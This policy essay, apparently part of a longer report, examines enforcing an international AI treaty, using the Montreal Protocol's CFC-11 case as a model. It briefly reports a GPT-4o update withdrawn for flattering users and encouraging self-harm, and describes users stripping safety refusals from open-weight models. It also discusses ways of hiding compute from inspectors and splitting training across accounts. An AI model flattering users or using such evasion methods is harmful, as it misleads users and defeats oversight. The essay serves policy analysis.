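Nobody outside China could have closed the factories. The Montreal Protocol relies on what governments report about their own industries, and neither its staff nor EIA could search a workshop in Henan. The Chinese government had the police, the courts and power over the chemical plants. It could also send officials from the capital to places where local officials were protecting local companies. By contrast, Pakistan's government exercised little or no control over Khan while he sold centrifuges abroad.

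A government with this power also needs a reason to use it. China had signed the treaty, and NRDC's *Chilling News* notes that many Chinese companies had received help from the treaty's fund to switch to safer substances. China's representatives at first said they could not confirm EIA's calculations, according to Dialogue Earth. But the treaty's members meet regularly, and in November 2018 they asked their scientific panel to investigate. China would have to answer to them at later meetings, where they would have new measurements. It had little to lose by ending the production, since the violators were small companies and not a state programme. A government that was secretly producing something for its own army would have had much less reason to cooperate.

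### What the stations could not see

Air measurements can show that total emissions have risen without identifying the factories responsible. A single workshop releasing 100 tonnes a year would have gone unnoticed because the uncertainty in the total was 5,000 tonnes. The scientists noticed the problem only because many producers broke the ban at once. Even the whole increase added just 0.2% a year to the CFC-11 already in the air, which helps explain why detection took five years. In 2016 the researchers were still asking at conferences whether emissions or air movements were the cause.

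That delay was tolerable because damage to the ozone layer depends on total emissions over many years. Many other dangerous activities leave no such lasting trace. A data centre, for example, has to be found by physical signs such as its buildings and power supply ("Hidden data centres under a proposed AI treaty").

The stations also could not detect gas that had not yet escaped. Much of the illegal CFC-11 is probably still inside foam and will leak for decades. In eastern China alone, this stock may have grown by up to 112,000 tonnes, several times the region's yearly emissions at their peak. Some of the illegal CFC-11 may have left China, since traders told EIA they could easily export it mixed into other foam ingredients.

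Large parts of the world had no suitable stations nearby. Gosan and Hateruma gave good estimates only for an eastern part of China with about 35% of the country's population. Nobody has established where the rest of the global increase came from, though the decline in 2019 suggests that emissions fell in other places too. Chipperfield and colleagues say relatively few regions estimate their emissions from measurements downwind. The Conversation (2019) argued that more stations would let scientists identify future violations faster. China planned to start building its own network in 2021 and begin monitoring in 2022. A national network can help a government find violators within its borders, but other countries will trust it only if they can see the data.

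### A larger leak that is legal

The treaty still allows companies to produce ozone-depleting substances as feedstock, meaning ingredients for other chemicals. Negotiators exempted this use because they assumed that only 0.5% of production would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) project in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that 3.6% will escape between 2024 and 2100 if nothing changes, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's summary, *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*.

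These leaks could delay the recovery of the ozone layer at middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years. The estimate is a projection and covers many substances, so it is not directly comparable with the figures for CFC-11. Still, the exemption may do several times more damage than the illegal factories did. Better policing of the production ban cannot stop these leaks, so the treaty's members would have to limit the exempt uses or require companies to contain the gases better.

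## Hidden data centres under a proposed AI treaty

Unlike a factory that makes CFC-11, a secret data centre releases nothing that scientists could measure thousands of kilometres away. Its heat and noise fade within a short distance, so finding it depends on spotting its building, electricity supply, purchases and staff. All of these are harder to spot when the data centre is smaller, so a treaty that limits AI could fail if a small data centre is enough to break its limits.

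How small a data centre must be to escape a treaty's controls depends on the treaty's limits. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty with numerical limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, so we can calculate what a violator would need. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

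### What the draft treaty would ban

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any training below these limits | Above 10^22 FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Keeping AI chips in one cluster | Above 16 H100-equivalents | The chips must be in a registered facility that inspectors monitor |

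The proposed ban on training starts at a tenth of the computing that brings a model under the EU's strictest AI rules. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit, including DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The drafters chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because better methods will make a model of any given size more capable. The limit for further training of existing models is lower still, since anyone can already download many of the older ones.

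Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly anyone would own that many by accident. Chips count as one cluster if they share a building, work together on a task, or are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than an ordinary internet connection.

The United States and China would run the treaty through an executive council, in which each would have a veto. Member countries would have 120 days to register every cluster above the limit and move its chips to monitored sites. The drafters' timetable for finding the clusters puts those above 10,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but allows two years for the smallest. A country could therefore miss the 120-day deadline without hiding anything.

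### How long a hidden cluster would need

Suppose that a cluster has n chips, that each can perform p operations a second, and that training uses a share u of that speed. A training run of C operations then takes

C / (n × p × u)

seconds. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, a hidden cluster would reach the 10^24 limit in the times in the middle column.

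| H100s in the cluster | Time at 40% of top speed | Time on the drafters' assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years |
| 100 | 10 months | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 day |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours |

Scher and colleagues assume that the violator computes with 8-bit numbers, which doubles the chip's speed, and reaches half of the resulting maximum speed. They call these assumptions realistic but optimistic.

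The 16-chip limit makes sense on either set of figures, because few violators would wait two to five years for a model that others had long since surpassed. But a violator with 100 chips could break the ban within a year, and one with 1,000 could do so within about a month. To prevent this, inspectors would have to find clusters far smaller than the data centres in the news.

### Why undeclared chips are the weak point

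Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, asked at what size each part of such a treaty stops working. (A GPU is the type of chip that most AI developers use.) They compared eight proposals, including this draft, and divided enforcement into three tasks. Inspectors have to prevent banned training on registered chips, make sure new chips go to registered sites, and find existing chips that nobody has declared.

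Registered chips are the easiest to control. Inspectors can watch them with cameras, measure their power use and repeat part of a declared job to check that the owner described it truthfully. If doubts remain, they can cut the electricity to the whole building. These methods work for small clusters as well as large ones, although supervising many sites costs more.

Governments could track new chips from the factory ("AI chips"), or halt production if tracking failed. A secret chip factory would evade these controls, but it would be larger and easier to find than the clusters it supplied.

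Cutting the power to a data centre requires knowing where it is, so this last resort is unavailable for undeclared chips. Smaller clusters are harder to find because they look more like ordinary buildings, and there are more such buildings to rule out. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden data centres to be the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous training needs less computing. Their post *Is a pause enforceable?* concludes that a pause seems enforceable as long as a dangerous training run needs more than roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents.

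The three tasks affect one another. If every new chip went to a registered site, the hidden stock could not grow after the treaty began, and it would shrink as chips wore out, typically after a few years. But the paper's confident assessment of new chips considers only technical feasibility. It leaves out law, commerce and national sovereignty, which already weaken today's export controls.

### What satellites, power records and informants can find

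| H100-equivalents | Power | Satellites | Electricity records | Informants and documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment looks too large for the building | High and steady use, as at a smelter or cryptocurrency mine | Many workers, suppliers and permits |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Same type of coolers as a hospital or hotel | Similar to a cold store or large hospital | Fewer people and documents |
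| 100 | 100 kW | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Similar to millions of businesses | Very few people |

Cooling equipment is the best clue to a hidden data centre in a satellite image. A cluster of 10,000 H100s fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machines. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious. A cluster of 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled machines like those on a supermarket roof, so its cooling equipment would not stand out.

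In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer built a program that looks for data centres in satellite pictures. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to show that such a program always misses small data centres, because one that recognised half of them would still miss all four about 6% of the time.

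Electricity records can reveal a site that looks normal from above. Data centres use power steadily day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. However, the records belong to power companies, and a foreign inspector can consult them only with the host country's permission. An owner can also keep a site's power use out of the records by generating electricity there. Many innocent sites also fit the pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which use as much power as a very large AI data centre.

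Instruments on the ground can add little to a search. Ground vibrations from fans and compressors could help confirm that a suspected underground site contains machinery, but only if sensors are nearby. The heaviest data traffic in AI training stays inside the data centre, where outsiders cannot observe it.

Scher and colleagues estimate similar limits. They think intelligence services could probably locate clusters of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. For smaller clusters they rely on sales records, black-market monitoring and whistleblowers, which they rate as very useful even for clusters of 16. These ratings are the treaty drafters' judgement, and no government has tested the methods on AI chips in this way.

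### Deliberate concealment

The 10,000 figure is for data centres that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might go unnoticed if somebody hid them, though the largest would be difficult to conceal. They also point out that the figure rests on one piece of open research, by Clymer. That research shows that data centres of this size can be detected, but it can't establish the smallest detectable size. Intelligence agencies may already be able to detect smaller ones, and a patient search with several methods probably would.

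Combining detection methods helps most when their errors are independent. If satellites and power records each independently had a 50% chance of exposing a site, using both would raise the chance to 75%. But a violator can choose a disguise that defeats both, such as a working factory that would account for the cooling equipment and the electricity bill. Using both methods could then be little better than using the stronger one alone, and only an inspector or an informant would see what was inside.

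A government might also put its cluster under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a government could do this with 100,000 H100-equivalents. The cluster would need 150 to 200 MW, which existing submarine cables can carry, and cold water would remove the heat. At 2 MW per sealed capsule, it would take 75 to 100 capsules on a few hectares of seabed. That is far beyond what anyone has tried. Microsoft's best-known experiment, off the Orkney Islands from 2018 to 2020, used a single 240 kW capsule with no AI chips.

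Repairs are the main obstacle to running a hidden data centre underwater. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100 chips, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half-hour. Technicians on land can clean a cable or replace a part by hand, but those at sea would have to raise the capsule first. A state could install many spare parts and connections in advance, but this would be expensive and cause long delays.

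Once such a cluster was running, outsiders would struggle to find it. In most coastal waters, currents would spread its heat until the change in surface temperature was smaller than natural variation. Underwater microphones would probably have to be within 5 to 20 km to pick it up, which usually means inside the other country's territorial waters, and the people listening could mistake a wind farm or a pumping station for a data centre.

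Building the cluster would be much more conspicuous. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the heavy power cables. Satellites can track these ships. The capsules would also have to come from the few shipyards able to make them. Teague and colleagues conclude that a violator would find it much easier to use a mine or an ordinary industrial building. Their study rules out one exotic hiding place, but construction attracts the least attention at the likelier ones.

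### Counting the world's chips

A search from outside can miss clusters of 1,000 or more AI chips, so the treaty depends on a complete register of these chips. A gap in the register can point to a hidden cluster, whatever the building looks like.

The best public count comes from Epoch AI, which estimates chip ownership from company disclosures and analysts' figures. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. The figures appear to be in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of the world's total.

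The first part of the count is easy because ownership is highly concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners, and Epoch AI has no definitive breakdown of this group.

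Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million untraced chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That limit is very high, because a million H100-equivalents would be enough for 100 clusters of 10,000, each of which could be used to break the training ban in three days.

The limit may also be too low, because knowing who owns a chip doesn't mean knowing where it is. Epoch AI's separate survey of large data centres has located only about 15% of the world's chips. A government that wanted to cheat could take chips from a company publicly known to own them and move them before inspectors arrived, and the count would still show an owner for every chip.

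A full register would have to be very accurate to reveal a hidden cluster, because a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents, which could reach the ban's limit in a month, is about one part in 20,000 of the world's stock. Companies know their own purchases much more precisely than outsiders do, so mandatory declarations and sales records would be much more accurate than Epoch AI's estimates. Chips that smugglers have already sold would be the hardest to count.

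Inspectors can also check the number of chips a company declares against its other purchases. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using the records of companies that supply data centres, which need many specialised parts besides chips. If a company bought cooling and network equipment for 5,000 chips but declared only 2,000, inspectors would have a reason to visit.

### When a dangerous model needs fewer chips

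A fixed limit on computing becomes less protective as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor r each year, the number of years it takes to fall from N chips to n is

log(N / n) / log(r)

Scher and colleagues assume that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of three a year, a figure from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues. Ho and colleagues estimated that the requirement halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months, which corresponds to a factor of 5.3 to 1.8 a year. Progress also comes in jumps. They estimated that the transformer, the design most language models now use, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress.

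The rate could be higher in future, particularly if AI does more of the research, so the table also assumes two faster rates. One is a factor of six, just above the study's interval, and the other is a factor of 16, which would halve the requirement every three months. Each column starts with a model that 1,000 H100s can train in a month and shows how many H100s could later train an equally capable one in the same time.

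| Years later | 3 times a year | 6 times a year | 16 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 333 | 167 | 63 |
| 2 | 111 | 28 | 4 |
| 3 | 37 | 5 | Less than 1 |

The requirement falls to the treaty's 16-chip limit in just under four years at the slowest of these rates, and in about two years and four months or a year and a half at the others. After that, violators could train the model without registering anything, and the treaty's members would have to lower the limit to sizes at which detection hardly works.

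The same arithmetic applies to larger clusters. Suppose a dangerous capability needs a month on 100,000 H100s today, so satellites would probably notice the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten consider 10,000 H100s the smallest cluster that is mostly detectable. The requirement would fall to that size in about two years if it shrank by a factor of three a year, in 15 months at a factor of six and in 10 months at a factor of 16. After that, detection from outside would become unreliable even if nobody tried to hide the data centre.

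More efficient chips would shorten these periods further. Scher and Thiergart report that computing per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. A site that now needs 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents could therefore hold about 25,000 after two years without using more power or, presumably, needing more cooling.

### A ban on research

The drafters know that these trends would ruin their treaty, so they also want to restrict the research behind them. The draft would prohibit or control work on more efficient training methods, better AI chips and training spread over many sites. AI research for specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. If these restrictions worked, the rates in the table would fall sharply, and the treaty could last much longer.

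Restrictions on research would be harder to enforce than the limits on chips. Large research teams are visible, and the drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, whom officials could interview from time to time. But the drafters acknowledge that a project on a new approach to AI might involve only a few researchers with ordinary computers. Ideas also cannot be tracked by serial number as chips can, and people can copy them once they are published.

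The draft also lets owners keep running existing models, because many people depend on them. This is a problem if those models can do AI research. Scher and colleagues judged that it was not obvious the models of August 2025 could contribute much to it. If Amodei is right that AI now speeds up its own development, inspectors would have to check what the models were working on as well as whether anyone was training new ones. The drafters say this would be more invasive, and they are unsure how well it could work.

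### Inspections and whistleblowers

Inspectors would be permanently present at registered sites. They could also compare a building with its plans to check for hidden rooms for undeclared chips, a method from nuclear inspections that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends.

Under the draft, a country can request a challenge inspection of an unregistered site when it has credible information about a violation. The host must let inspectors in within 24 hours. Until then, officials may watch the site and search vehicles that leave it, to keep the owner from driving the chips away.

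A challenge inspection needs the agreement of the whole executive council. Since the United States and China both sit on it, either could block an inspection on its own territory. The drafters modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against it. Blocking an inspection would look suspicious, but the other side would not learn what was in the building.

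The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country. Suppose a satellite search covers a million buildings in one country and wrongly flags one in 10,000. That would produce 100 false leads, which would take five years to inspect. Domestic police could check many more buildings, but this would not reassure a rival country that suspected the government itself of cheating.

Whistleblowers can expose a site that looks ordinary from outside, much as informants exposed Khan's network. The draft would prohibit employment contracts from forbidding people to report violations, and member countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The drafters also considered financial rewards but worried that governments would see them as paying people to betray their country.

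Whistleblower protection works best against large projects. If each person who knows about a secret data centre has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 87% with 200 people but only 10% with ten. A government can also choose loyal staff and tell most of them little about the purpose of their work. But such a treaty would probably come into force only if many people feared advanced AI, and some of the staff might share that fear.

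### Countries that refuse to join

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, somebody else would probably reach the same point in a couple of years. They therefore want nearly every country to join the treaty, and they expect American and Chinese influence to bring most of them in.

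Treaty members could buy AI chips and use them under supervision, but normally could not sell chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty. Those countries could still rent computing power from members, where inspectors would monitor its use. These rules would give a country without its own chip industry a good reason to join, but would have less effect on one that already has a large stock of chips or can make them.

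A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or destroy them under supervision. A government that leaves to build advanced AI is unlikely to comply. The drafters themselves cite North Korea, which left the main nuclear treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

If sanctions and diplomacy failed, the draft would allow members to sabotage a dangerous project through cyberattacks, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The draft treats such attacks as self-defence, and other members would be expected not to retaliate. But a country that never signed would have made no such commitment. Attacking a non-member with nuclear weapons could start a war worse than many of the dangers the treaty is meant to prevent. If that country's government expected this risk to deter its enemies,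 it would have little reason to fear an attack.

Force also requires a known target. Members could use it to deter a country from openly building a data centre with 100,000 chips, or to destroy the site before training finished. If 1,000 chips were hidden in an unmarked warehouse, members would first have to find them through an informant or a gap in the sales records, and they might have only a month to act.

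## Small AI developers and models on home computers

The draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 AI chips unregistered, and many people who could misuse AI need fewer than that. How many they need depends on whether they want to train a new model, alter a published one, or run one. The training costs below assume that an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour and runs at 40% of its top speed.

| Activity | Hardware | Rough cost | Who could notice |
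|---|---|---|---|
| Training at California's threshold (10^26 FLOP) | 32,000 H100s for three months | $175 million | Cloud and power companies, suppliers, many staff |
| Training at the draft treaty's limit (10^24 FLOP) | 1,000 H100s for a month | $1.8 million | The cloud company, or a few suppliers |
| Altering a published model | One or a few chips for hours or days | Under $200 for a small model in 2023, more for a large one | The cloud company, if the user rents |
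| Running a large published model | Three or more H100s | About $8 an hour | The cloud company, or whoever sold the chips |
| Running a small published model | One gaming card | Up to $2,500, plus electricity | Nobody outside the home |

Training is the only one of these activities that is still expensive, and it is getting cheaper. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls about a thousandfold in five years. At that rate, a model that costs $175 million to train today would cost $175,000 in 2031, which a small company or a criminal group could afford.

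### Customer checks for rented computing

Small developers usually rent their chips from cloud companies. These companies already have their customers' names, payment details and usage records, so they could check customers at little extra cost. American law hardly requires such checks. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted.

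Export law also covers some of this. BIS advised in May 2025 that a company may need a licence to supply or support a cloud provider if it knows the chips will be used to train models for Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* warns that ignoring obvious signs could be enough for a penalty, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking how the chips will be used. The rule of November 2026 went further, but applies only to large amounts of computing for Chinese companies ("AI chips").

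In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, the law that BIS wanted for rented chips (CM Trade Law, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The Senate has not passed it. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, argues that the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. Both versions are about foreign adversaries, so an American or German customer who rents 500 H100s would still face only the checks that the cloud company chose to make.

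### Work divided among accounts

Even a strict check can fail if it applies only above a certain amount of computing, because a customer can divide a training run among several accounts or cloud companies. Money launderers divide a large deposit into small ones in the same way. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way to detect this from records that cloud companies mostly keep already.

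A cloud company would flag any job that is large, fast or closely connected enough to be part of a frontier training run, then add up each customer's flagged jobs. Jobs that run at the same time would count as one if they exchange a lot of data, as the parts of a training run normally have to. A customer could disguise training by adding other activity, but would still have to do the computing that the training needs.

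The method also slows down customers who stay below its limit. They should need at least three years to train a frontier model, by which time others will have overtaken it. Performing 10^26 operations in three years takes about 2,700 H100s, and few customers rent that many. Performing 10^24 operations, the draft treaty's limit, in the same time takes about 27. Many ordinary companies rent 27 chips, so if regulators used the method to find small training runs, it would produce far more false alarms.

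Seferis and Fist reason through each kind of evasion but did not test their method on records of frontier training, because the public datasets of cloud jobs do not represent it. They also assume that fewer than ten companies can host such training, and that these companies know who their customers are and share that information, though companies currently share very little of it. If a customer can open accounts in the names of several shell companies, the total for each name may stay small enough to escape attention.

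### Training over the internet

A developer could avoid the large cloud companies by combining many small sets of chips over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from the way the biggest companies link their own data centres with private cables. Those data centres are large and easy to find, whereas the participants in an internet run could be small firms or people with a few chips each, in dozens of countries.

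The obstacle to training a large model across home computers is bandwidth. In ordinary training, every set of chips works through a batch of text, calculates how the model should change, and sends the result to the others before any of them starts the next batch. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates how long these exchanges would take for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Over a typical home connection, which uploads 60 million bits a second, each exchange would take about eight days. Training needs about 235,000 exchanges, so it would take roughly 5,000 years.

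Participants can save most of that time by communicating less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each one trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before combining its changes with everyone else's. That would cut the time from 5,000 years to ten. Sending each number with 4 bits instead of 32 would cut it by another factor of eight, to about 15 months.

Training this way is less efficient because the participants' copies of the model diverge between exchanges. Going from one participant to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computing. If the trend continued, a run with 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computing as one in a single data centre. Each participant also needs enough memory for a full copy of the model, which rules out gaming cards for large models. Some developers give each participant only part of the model, but the parts then have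 to exchange data more often.

The runs so far have been small:

- Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters and took about 6 × 10^22 operations.
- The largest runs that Epoch AI had found by December 2025 took up to 6 × 10^23 operations, about a thousandth of its estimate for frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4.
- Covenant AI was then training a model with 72 billion parameters. It described the finished model in March 2026 and reported about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text) of training data, which implies roughly 5 × 10^23 operations.

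The Covenant run therefore used about half of the computing that the draft treaty would allow. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used in internet training runs has been growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends held, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that its organisers can gather enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project in history, simulated proteins on its members' computers. At its peak speed, it could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, enough to train a leading model of 2023 or 2024.

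Training over the internet is therefore a poor way to reach the frontier this decade, and Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reaches a similar conclusion. Such training is a bigger problem for a treaty with low limits, because participants could jointly exceed them without any one of them having a large cluster. The projects so far have recruited strangers in public and announced their results, so they are easy to find. Stopping one would be harder, because participants in other countries could continue after a government had shut down those in its own.

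### Why nobody can recall a published model

Most people who want to use AI for harm don't need to train a model, because they can download one. An open-weight model is a set of files, and every copy works as well as the original. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of its closed models, after outsiders found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it is an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

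Developers protect closed models in several ways that don't work once a model is on somebody else's computer. They run filters that block dangerous questions and answers, but a person who runs the model at home can leave the filters out. They watch for suspicious customers, but a downloaded model has no connection to its developer. They also train models to refuse harmful requests, but users can weaken those refusals with further training. Thousands of text models with disabled safeguards are available online. Users also sometimes damage the safeguards by accident when they adapt a model to their own work.

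In June 2026 a security consultant told Axios that members of Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to help with hacking (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). The discussions show that criminals had noticed the model soon after its release, but not how many attacks followed.

The most promising safeguard is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data. One team filtered its data for less than 1% of the cost of training, but also removed many harmless documents. Casper and colleagues report that filters have greatly reduced some models' knowledge of biological risks, but that a similar attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering seems to work best when developers remove a whole field of science. It may never work well for hacking, because repairing a weakness takes much the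 same knowledge as exploiting it.

### How soon a home computer is enough

A published model poses a risk on home computers only if it is small enough to run on one. In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models overall with the best that can run on a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a top gaming card that then cost less than $2,500. The models that ran on the card matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI cautions that developers often tune small models to well-known tests, so the lag on real-world tasks may be somewhat longer.

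Memory is the main limit. If each parameter takes 4 bits, 64 billion parameters would fill the card's 32 gigabytes and leave no room for the model's calculations. The open-weight GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so it would need at least five such cards. A hobbyist could build that machine, but most people would rent a server, so the cloud company could again act as a check.

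Models on home computers may take longer to match the leading models at hacking than on test scores. In a conference talk, *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) predicts that a model as good as GLM-5.2 will run on one RTX 5090 in about 18 months. The best open-weight models were already four to seven months behind the leading models on cyber tasks ("Agreements among the leading AI companies"), so the total delay would be about two years. This is one speaker's forecast, but a delay of one or two years is short compared with the decades for which governments have kept enriched uranium out of private hands.

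### Developers, hosting sites and users

The developer has the most control, because if it never publishes a model's weights, there are no copies to recall. In 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security companies tested the model. Two weeks is long enough to find an obvious problem, but too short for thousands of software makers to prepare. OpenAI and Anthropic have a lasting restriction that requires organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking.

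Withholding the weights of a dangerous model protects the public only if every developer able to build one does the same. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that developers should release weights only when there is good evidence that they can manage the risks. It also observes that the industry has no common standard, so one company can publish a kind of model that another considers too dangerous. If ten developers have similar models and each has an independent 20% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one publishes is 89%.

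Controls can also apply to the sites that host models. Hugging Face, the largest, offered more than 200,000 text models in July 2025. If it removes a dangerous model, casual users will have trouble finding another copy, but people who already have the files can keep them and post them elsewhere. Removal would probably work like the limits on cold medicine ("Chemicals for drugs and bombs"), which stopped amateurs but didn't end the supply.

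Model licences forbid certain uses, but developers can rarely enforce them against users. Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models although the licence prohibits it. Governments can do more because they can punish people, but they first have to find out what someone is doing on a private computer (see "Surveillance of everyone").

### The test case of sexual abuse imagery

Laws against AI-generated sexual images of children are the best test of rules for individual users. Almost everyone condemns making these images, the penalties are severe, and police forces already have specialist units. The tools used to make them are mostly altered open-weight image models, according to Casper and colleagues, and these run on home computers.

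In Britain, making or possessing child sexual abuse images is a crime even if they are computer-generated. In 2025 the government introduced a bill that would also punish making, possessing or supplying an AI model designed to produce them, with up to five years in prison. Ministers later added an exception so that approved organisations could test whether ordinary models can produce such images without risking prosecution.

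The European Union has concentrated on suppliers. From 2 December 2026, an amendment to its AI Act bans AI systems for producing this material, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). But the act's duties do not apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so prosecuting them is a matter for criminal law. The EU's 2011 directive on child abuse material lets member states exempt realistic artificial images that someone makes and keeps for private use, provided that no real child's image was used to make them and there is no risk that they will spread. The Commission proposed a stricter directive in 2024.

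The laws on tools are too new for a useful record, but older offences give some idea of what the police can achieve. In February 2025 Europol announced 25 arrests in an operation against a Danish man's online platform for AI-generated abuse images. Investigators had identified 273 suspects and arrested about one in 11 of them by then. In Britain, the National Crime Agency has reported about 800 arrests a month for online sexual offences against children. It also estimates that 710,000 to 840,000 British adults pose some sexual risk to children. A year's arrests equal 1.1% to 1.4% of that estimate, though many of those adults may never offend online.

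Police usually find offenders through their contact with other people. The Danish platform had paying users. Hugh Nelson, whom a British court jailed for 18 years in 2024, sold images he had made from photographs of real children, and an undercover officer met him in an online chat room. Police are much less likely to find someone who downloads a model, uses it alone and shares nothing.

These laws are still worth having, because each arrest can protect children and the risk of prison may deter others. They would be far less adequate against a use of AI that could kill thousands of people the first time it succeeded. A person planning such an attack would not need to trade files with strangers beforehand.

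### Nonproliferation or preparation

The dispute over open-weight models is about what governments should do if they can't control users. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang favour nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous models away from malicious people. In a 2025 paper, they propose tracking AI chips, protecting model weights from theft, and building safeguards into companies' models. They argue that enough people want to cause mass harm that some will try, and that a single success could be catastrophic.

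Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, agrees with this account of the danger in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* but expects the remedy to fail. She distinguishes controlling the frontier from controlling a fixed ability, such as helping a beginner attack a power grid. Reaching the frontier always takes a very large number of chips, but a fixed ability takes fewer every year, so inspectors would have to watch ever smaller clusters and, in the end, private computers. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium, until the traces in an ordinary plot of land were enough.

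Toner's alternative is to use the adaptation buffer, the time between an ability's first appearance in leading models and its wide availability. Defenders can learn from leading models what attackers will soon be able to do, and governments and companies can then repair software, screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and plan for recovery. Toner supports modest delays in publishing powerful models because they lengthen the buffer. Her practical disagreement with Hendrycks and his co-authors is therefore smaller than it sounds, at least for the next year or two. They disagree about whether the restrictions should be permanent.

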